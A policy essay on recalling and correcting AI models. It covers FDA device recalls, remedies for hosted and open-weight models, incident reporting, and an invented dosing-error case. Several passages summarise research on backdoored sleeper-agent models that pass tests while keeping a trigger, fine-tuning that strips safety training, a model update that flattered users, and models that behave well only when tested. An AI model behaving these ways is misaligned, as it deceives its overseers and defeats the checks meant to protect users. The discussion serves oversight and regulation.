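The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI as a medical device when it is used to read scans or predict illness. The agency counts a correction as a recall even if the device stays in the hospital. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), by Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues, covers the 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them, or about 6 percent, a total of 182 times.

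About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorization. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by lost or delayed function. The study linked recalls to a lack of clinical validation, and most AI devices reach the American market by a route that does not generally require trials on patients. The early recalls therefore suggest that some of the testing needed before release took place only after the devices were on the market.

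The figures don't show how often the AI itself was at fault, because an AI-enabled scanner can be recalled for a bad cable. They also don't account for how much each device was used. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90 percent of the recalls. Their devices may have been worse, or hospitals may have used them more and so found more faults.

The FDA has also tried to make safe updates easier. A maker normally needs new clearance for a significant change to a device, which discourages makers from improving a model with new data. A 2022 law lets the agency approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, what results are acceptable, and the risks. The maker can then release any change that fits the plan without seeking new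 clearance.

This works because a device has a stated purpose. If a program looks for strokes on brain scans, the maker and the FDA can agree in advance on how many strokes it may miss after an update. A provider could make similar promises about parts of a general-purpose model, such as its replies to people who mention suicide. But it could not list every use that an update might affect. Even Waymo, with a much narrower product, did not foresee that a better way of predicting traffic would cause trouble with school buses.

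### Remedies for a general-purpose model

A provider can choose among several remedies for a hosted model. The quickest ones leave the weights alone, so the underlying tendency remains.

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it can break | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions | A bad rule, or a missing one | Unrelated tasks | Repeat the failed conversations many times, along with ordinary ones |
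| Add or tighten a filter | Harmful content that software can recognize | Harmless requests that look similar | Count both kinds of error, and try rewording the harmful requests |
| Retrain the model | A tendency in the weights | Other abilities and safeguards | Use tests that the trainers have not seen, then release in stages |
| Roll back to an earlier version | A fault that came with an update | Later improvements and safety fixes | Test the old version for the same fault in the current product |
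| Limit some users or uses | Harm concentrated in one group or task | Access for people wrongly shut out | Try to get around the limit, and count wrong refusals |
| Withdraw the model | Further harm from that model | Every legitimate use | Confirm that every route to it is closed, and see what people use instead |

**Instructions and filters**

Changing a model's instructions is the natural remedy when they caused the fault. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI blamed instructions that had been active for about 16 hours, and removed them. But a model processes its instructions along with the rest of the conversation, so their effect can fade as the conversation gets longer. An instruction can also cause new problems. Anthropic found that a request for shorter replies made its programming assistant slightly worse.

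Filters are more predictable, but when harmful requests are rare, they can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 99 percent of those and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it will block 99 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. A provider might accept that many wrongly blocked requests to prevent help with a biological weapon, but it would not be worthwhile to prevent mildly bad tax advice.

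**Retraining and rollback**

Retraining is the only remedy in the table that changes the tendency itself, and its side effects are the hardest to predict. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Because the training was deliberately bad, the result doesn't establish that a well-meant correction would have the same effect, but it is a reason for providers to test much more than the behavior they set out to change.

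A retrained model can also pass the test without losing the fault. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models that misbehaved when a prompt contained a particular trigger. They then trained the models to behave well on prompts that provoked the bad behavior. This taught the models to recognize the real trigger more precisely, so they behaved well in the tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. The researchers had planted this fault, and ordinary faults may be easier to remove. Still, a provider that retrains a model on complaints should test it on conversations left out of the training.

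Rolling back to an earlier version avoids new training, and OpenAI did this within days to undo a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. Rollback works only if the earlier version was acceptable and the provider has kept it in working order, along with its instructions and filters.

**Limits on users and uses**

In November 2025, Character.AI stopped people under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Like Waymo's freeway ban, this remedy limits one use of the product and keeps the rest, and a company can apply it without knowing why the model fails.

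A chatbot company cannot enforce an age limit as easily as a robotaxi company can control where its cars go, because it has to work out who is typing. Some teenagers will pass as adults, and some adults will have to prove their age. An age limit also does not protect adults with the same vulnerabilities, so limits like this suit harms that are concentrated in the group they cover.

### People who depend on a withdrawn model

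Withdrawing a hosted model is the surest way to stop it from doing more harm, but it can also hurt users who have grown attached to the model, a problem that didn't arise with the Firestone 500. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested that they had lost a friend, a partner or a writing companion. OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days.

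OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. If that share applied to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, it would be about 800,000 people.

The companion app Replika had caused similar distress in February 2023 when it removed erotic role-play, and moderators of a user forum posted links to suicide prevention services. The people most attached to a model may be both the ones it is harming and the ones most at risk if it is withdrawn suddenly. Their distress is therefore weak evidence that the model was good for them, but it is a good reason to plan the withdrawal carefully.

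Advance notice helps when the harm develops slowly, because people can save their conversations and get used to a replacement, but it also leaves them exposed for longer. If a model is encouraging suicide, the provider should shut it down at once and offer support to the people affected. The replacement also needs testing, since some users will try to recreate the old personality in it or move to an app with fewer safeguards.

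OpenAI cited low use and better models when it retired GPT-4o, and it did not treat the retirement as a recall, although lawsuits over several deaths involved the model. It gave users who believed the model had helped them no finding that it was dangerous, and it made no admission to families who believed the model had killed someone. The retirement ended most of the exposure without resolving whether GPT-4o was defective. Ford's tire offer would have had much the same effect if NHTSA had closed its case.

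Withdrawal can also destroy evidence. A court or regulator may want to test the model years later, so a provider should keep the weights even after it closes access. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

### Open-weight models

A developer cannot apply any of these remedies to a copy that someone has already downloaded unless that person cooperates. In February 2023 Meta released its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating.

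In November 2025, Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, a website for developers, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her. People who had downloaded the weights could still use the model.

A developer can still publish a corrected version and warn people about the old one. It can also ask the websites that host models to remove copies of the faulty version and cloud companies to stop offering it. These steps would probably persuade most established businesses to stop using the faulty version, since they worry about their reputations and legal liability, but wouldn't stop someone who wants the fault from keeping it. Nobody would know the recall's completion rate, because a download count doesn't show how many copies exist or are in use.

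The corrected version may not stay corrected either. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. People also retrain open-weight models or merge them with others, then publish the results under new names. A fault can pass into these derived models, whose users may not know which model theirs came from, whereas Firestone had a list of the brands that sold its tires.

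Open weights make a fault easier to investigate. The developer can't change a downloaded copy, so a researcher can test the exact version that caused a complaint, even years later and without the developer's permission. A hospital that depends on the model can keep using it while looking for a replacement, and can sometimes fix the fault itself. Because a recall would reach few of the copies, the developer has more reason to find serious faults before publishing the weights.

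## What a detection and recall procedure for AI models would need

Since 2023, researchers have published plans for most parts of an AI recall system. Some describe what a company should do once it knows that a model is failing, and others explain how a government could find out about the failure. A regulator would have to combine both kinds of plan and fill some gaps itself.

### Published proposals

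Five months after ChatGPT's release, Sutcliffe's *Large language models don't need a pause on research* (2023) called for "an immediate product recall" of such models. Tartaro's *Recall and Withdrawal of AI systems* adapts an international standard for consumer products to describe how a company might carry one out. The company would decide in advance who can order a recall, rehearse one, and keep track of everywhere its system is running. After a recall, it would check whether it had worked.

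Alessio Tartaro, an AI ethicist, based this procedure on his 2023 paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*, which treats recall as a last resort. The paper would allow recalls for breaches of ethical norms as well as for injuries, so an AI research assistant that invented citations could be recalled. Those grounds are broad, and each company sets its own threshold under the procedure.

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published the same year by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sets out a more detailed plan. It lists five kinds of correction: blocking certain users, limiting how much people can use a model, removing features, banning some uses, and shutting the model down. Developers would decide beforehand what evidence triggers each one and write the corrections into their contracts. They would also agree on a backup, such as an older model or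 human staff, with customers like emergency services. The plan excludes open-weight models.

Other proposals deal with how a government would learn of a problem. Drug regulators rely on adverse-event reporting, in which doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers and users send similar reports about AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls such a system "a critical first step" toward judging regulation by evidence. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), Robusto asks Congress for a national hub for voluntary reports. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests a board to investigate the causes of serious AI incidents.

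*Position* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) focuses on flaws that outside researchers find, possibly before anyone is hurt. It proposes a standard form for reporting a flaw, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a way to send each report to every company the flaw might affect. Relying on these reports could be faster than counting injuries, and sharing them suits AI because the same trick often works on models from different companies.

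The newest proposals are meant to make reports comparable. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that existing reporting forms differ even on basic points. The European Commission's form has a field for an incident's end date but doesn't specify whether this is the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. The paper includes a draft of a common template and guidelines for monitoring.

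### The procedure in order

These proposals and the practice of vehicle regulators suggest nine steps. Some form of each step exists in law, but mostly for other products or a narrow class of AI incidents.

| Step | Already in some law | Only proposed for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reports of harm | Providers of the most powerful models report serious incidents in the EU and mostly disasters in California | Routine reports from deployers and insurers |
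| 2. Usage figures | Large online services publish their monthly EU users | Conversations by topic and model version |
| 3. Version identifier | US tires carry one | An identifier stored with every reply |
| 4. Threshold for an inquiry | EU authorities can evaluate a system if they have sufficient reason to think it poses a risk | A number of reports set in advance |
| 5. Power to demand records | EU regulators and US state attorneys general have one | The same power for a US safety regulator dedicated to AI |
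| 6. Provisional finding and right of reply | NHTSA must publish its finding; the EU normally lets AI companies reply | Publication of provisional findings about AI models |
| 7. Graded orders | The EU's AI Act allows orders from compliance steps to recall | Similar powers in US bills |
| 8. Test of the remedy | NHTSA can investigate whether a vehicle recall worked | Independent tests of a corrected model |
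| 9. Notice to users | US vehicle and tire makers must notify owners | Warnings to people who may have acted on bad advice |

**Collecting reports**

People usually complain to whoever sold them the product. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll of consumers who had reported problems with products. About 81 percent had told the shop or service provider, 26 percent the manufacturer and only 10 percent a government agency. If a pharmacy's chatbot gives bad advice, the customer will probably complain to the pharmacy. Deployers would therefore need to forward complaints, and insurers would need to forward claims, to both the model's provider and the regulator.

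Automatic monitoring can't replace these reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. They also reviewed the published safety policies of 11 developers. Only Microsoft and Nvidia explicitly described tools for monitoring or tracing AI in other companies' products, though the others may have tools they don't mention.

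The cost could be hard on small firms. TRENDS's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organizations, and 9 percent of small companies, monitored the AI systems they used. But a small deployer could have a much lighter duty, such as forwarding each complaint to the provider with the date, the version identifier and a description of the harm. The provider would do the analysis. This solves the problem for firms that rent a hosted model, but not for a small company that runs its own modified open-weight model, because no provider has the logs.

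Companies might also avoid learning about harm so that they have less to report. A rule that required companies to report only their conclusions would reward firms that didn't analyze their injury claims, as Firestone said it didn't. A better rule would apply as soon as the company receives a complaint, as NHTSA's order on automated-driving crashes does. The regulator could also require some monitoring. The EU's voluntary code already asks companies to collect user feedback and give independent evaluators free access to their models, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025).

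The wording of a reporting duty affects what companies report. Wei and Heim describe research on US state laws that require companies to report data breaches. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches even when the thieves had stolen the key too. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 percent. But the objection is still partly right, because even a well-worded duty can't make a company discover a harm it has never tried to measure.

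Punishment also discourages reporting, and Wei and Heim found that few systems succeed at both punishing companies and learning from their mistakes. American aviation separates the two. Pilots and other staff can report errors confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. AI could have a similar channel for near misses, alongside compulsory reporting of injuries.

**Counting use and identifying versions**

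Reports are hard to interpret without usage figures. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when Americans sought support. Such failures rose from about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But conversations seeking this support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from 60 percent to 33 percent.

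Both rates are probably too high, because they rely on OpenAI's results for deliberately difficult conversations. The estimate also applies ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues estimate only a 59 percent probability that use had grown while the failure rate fell. A regulator that received counts from each provider, by topic and version, would not have to make these assumptions.

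To compare versions, the provider has to keep conversation logs, which are private and hard to anonymize. In many cases, though, the regulator could send the provider a test to run on its own servers, receive the counts, and then inspect only a small sample of the logs under strict rules. This should work for a wrong drug dose, which is visible in one short exchange. The privacy objection is much stronger for harm that builds up over months, because investigators need the longer histories.

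**Opening an inquiry**

A regulator that screens many chatbots for many kinds of harm will get some false alarms every month. It can tolerate them if an alarm leads only to a closer test, not to a shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues similarly recommend a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for drastic measures.

Once an inquiry is open, the regulator should ask for specific records. Wei and Heim recount how carmakers exploited unclear NHTSA requirements by giving confusing answers and denying that problems affected safety. One carmaker later recalled vehicles for the same problems NHTSA had identified. A chatbot's developer would find it harder to evade a request for the number of conversations about children's medicines, by week and version, than a request for "all safety information."

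**Making a finding and giving orders**

Officials could also use a recall power to punish a company they dislike, as some people suspected when Anthropic had to shut off its models in June 2026. If the regulator published its provisional finding, outsiders could check whether it had run the same test on competing models. In an emergency, the regulator might have to act before publishing a finding, but its order could expire after two weeks unless it published its reasons and heard the company's response.

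These safeguards limit political misuse but don't rule it out, because officials would still choose which companies to investigate and could leave a favored one alone. The EU has a similar problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that after a serious incident, the AI Act explicitly requires authorities to take measures such as a recall only for high-risk systems. For the most powerful general-purpose models, the Act leaves the response to the Commission's discretion.

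**Checking the remedy and telling users**

O'Brien and colleagues say a company should test a corrected model extensively before releasing it again, ideally with outside help, and should check that the repair hasn't caused new problems. They would have the company notify customers in order of risk, starting with those whose work is safety-critical. Tartaro adds that a notice should give the reason for the recall, what the recipient needs to do and where to get help. For a chatbot, the notice should also go to past users who might still rely on a bad answer.

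### An invented case

A recall procedure for AI models could look complete and still fail to start. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) observes that researchers have rarely checked whether harm from AI systems in use triggers legal duties.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users, who each have five conversations a week. One in 5,000 of these conversations, or 100,000 a week, is about how much medicine to give a child. The current version recommends a dangerously high dose in 0.2 percent of them. An update raises this to 1 percent, because the model more often mistakes a weight in pounds for one in kilograms and so recommends more than twice the right dose.

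| Each week | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about children's doses | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Dangerous answers | 200 | 1,000 |
| Children who need treatment, if 1 dangerous answer in 50 has this result | 4 | 20 |
| Reports that reach the regulator, if people report 1 case in 10 | 0.4 | 2 |

The update causes 800 more dangerous answers a week, but the chatbot has 500 million conversations in that time, so its overall error rate barely changes. Random checks would miss the fault too. A sample of a million conversations would include only about 200 on children's doses, with two dangerous answers among them, compared with an average of 0.4 before the update.

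The regulator should see the change if it counts reports about children's medicines separately. Over six weeks, it would expect 2.4 reports at the old rate and 12 at the new one. If it opens an inquiry at nine reports, the risk of a false alarm is just under 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catching the fault is about 84 percent.

| Time since the update | What happens | What could delay it |
|---|---|---|
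| Weeks 1–6 | Children are injured and reports build up | Parents don't mention the chatbot, or nobody records the version |
| Week 8 | The last reports arrive and the regulator opens an inquiry | Deployers are slow to forward complaints |
| Weeks 8–11 | The provider hands over counts and prepares a test | A court fight over privacy or trade secrets |
| Week 12 | The test confirms the fault and the regulator publishes a provisional finding | The provider no longer has the old version |
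| Week 14 | After hearing the provider, the regulator orders the chatbot to stop giving children's doses | The provider challenges the order |
| Weeks 15–20 | The provider corrects the model and testers check it | The correction doesn't work |

The test in week 12 is fairly easy. The provider takes 2,000 logged questions about children's doses and has both versions answer each one. Four pharmacists spending two minutes on each answer could check all 4,000 in a week. They should find about four dangerous answers from the old version and 20 from the new one.

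By the end of week 14, the update would have injured about 220 more children than the old version would have. The provider could prevent some of these injuries by blocking questions about children's doses as soon as the inquiry opens, since changing an instruction or filter takes hours. It might hesitate because injured families could present the change as an admission of fault. If the inquiry instead took 617 days, as NHTSA's preliminary evaluations once did on average, about 1,400 more children would be injured during the inquiry alone.

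A corrected model needs a larger test. If the correction removed only half of the increase, 2,000 answers would include about 12 dangerous ones, which is not clearly different from the usual four. With 10,000 answers, there would be about 60 dangerous ones instead of the usual 20. The provider could also use its logs to warn everyone who had asked about a child's dose since the update, which would cover about 1.4 million conversations.

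Under existing law, the provider might have to report these injuries in the EU, but probably not in California. A state attorney general could demand the provider's records, but no American safety agency has a clear duty to look for the pattern.

**Finding the fault sooner**

The procedure would work much faster if a pharmacist noticed the confusion between pounds and kilograms in the first week. With one good report, the provider would know what to test and could confirm the fault within days, which is the strength of the flaw reporting that Longpre and colleagues propose. The provider could also catch the fault before release if it happened to test questions about children's doses.

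In an app with 100,000 weekly users, the same fault would injure a child about once a year and produce one report a decade, so the regulator would need to run the test after any report of a serious injury. If the app uses a larger company's model, the regulator could also use a version identifier to combine the app's reports with those from other apps that use the same version.

### Harms that come too fast

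In the invented case, the regulator learns of the fault because children have been injured. That is bad for any fault, and unacceptable if the first failure could kill thousands of people. O'Brien and colleagues describe someone who uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen and then shares the design widely. The company can close the person's account and stop others from doing the same, but it can't undo the spread of the design.

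Developers could act on signs of danger before anyone is injured. O'Brien and colleagues' paper suggests restricting a model once there is proof that someone has used it to design a pathogen, or a harmless organism that requires similar skills. Most users would return to an older model, while a short list of customers with safety-critical uses kept access. Some responses would have to be automatic, like a nuclear reactor's shutdown when its sensors detect a serious fault. In one of the paper's scenarios, the night staff shut down a model while the chief executive is asleep.

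Near misses can also provide earlier evidence. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. A regulator that collected only injury reports would have missed most of the incidents the hospital could learn from. But near misses are most useful when a disaster resembles the smaller mistakes that come before it. There may be no minor pathogen designs to count before a dangerous one, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that a deceptive model might behave well whenever it detects a test.

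Faster action also makes the other objections more serious. Some automatic shutdowns will be false alarms, and an official who can act without a hearing can more easily abuse the power. O'Brien and colleagues note that a sudden shutdown can itself cost lives if people depend on the model. Backup systems and short-lived emergency orders reduce these dangers, but a government that insists on strong evidence will sometimes act too late.

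The objection therefore holds for sudden, irreversible harms. A recall might prevent a second disaster, although it may not if the model is open-weight. Preventing the first depends mainly on testing before release, security and limits on access.
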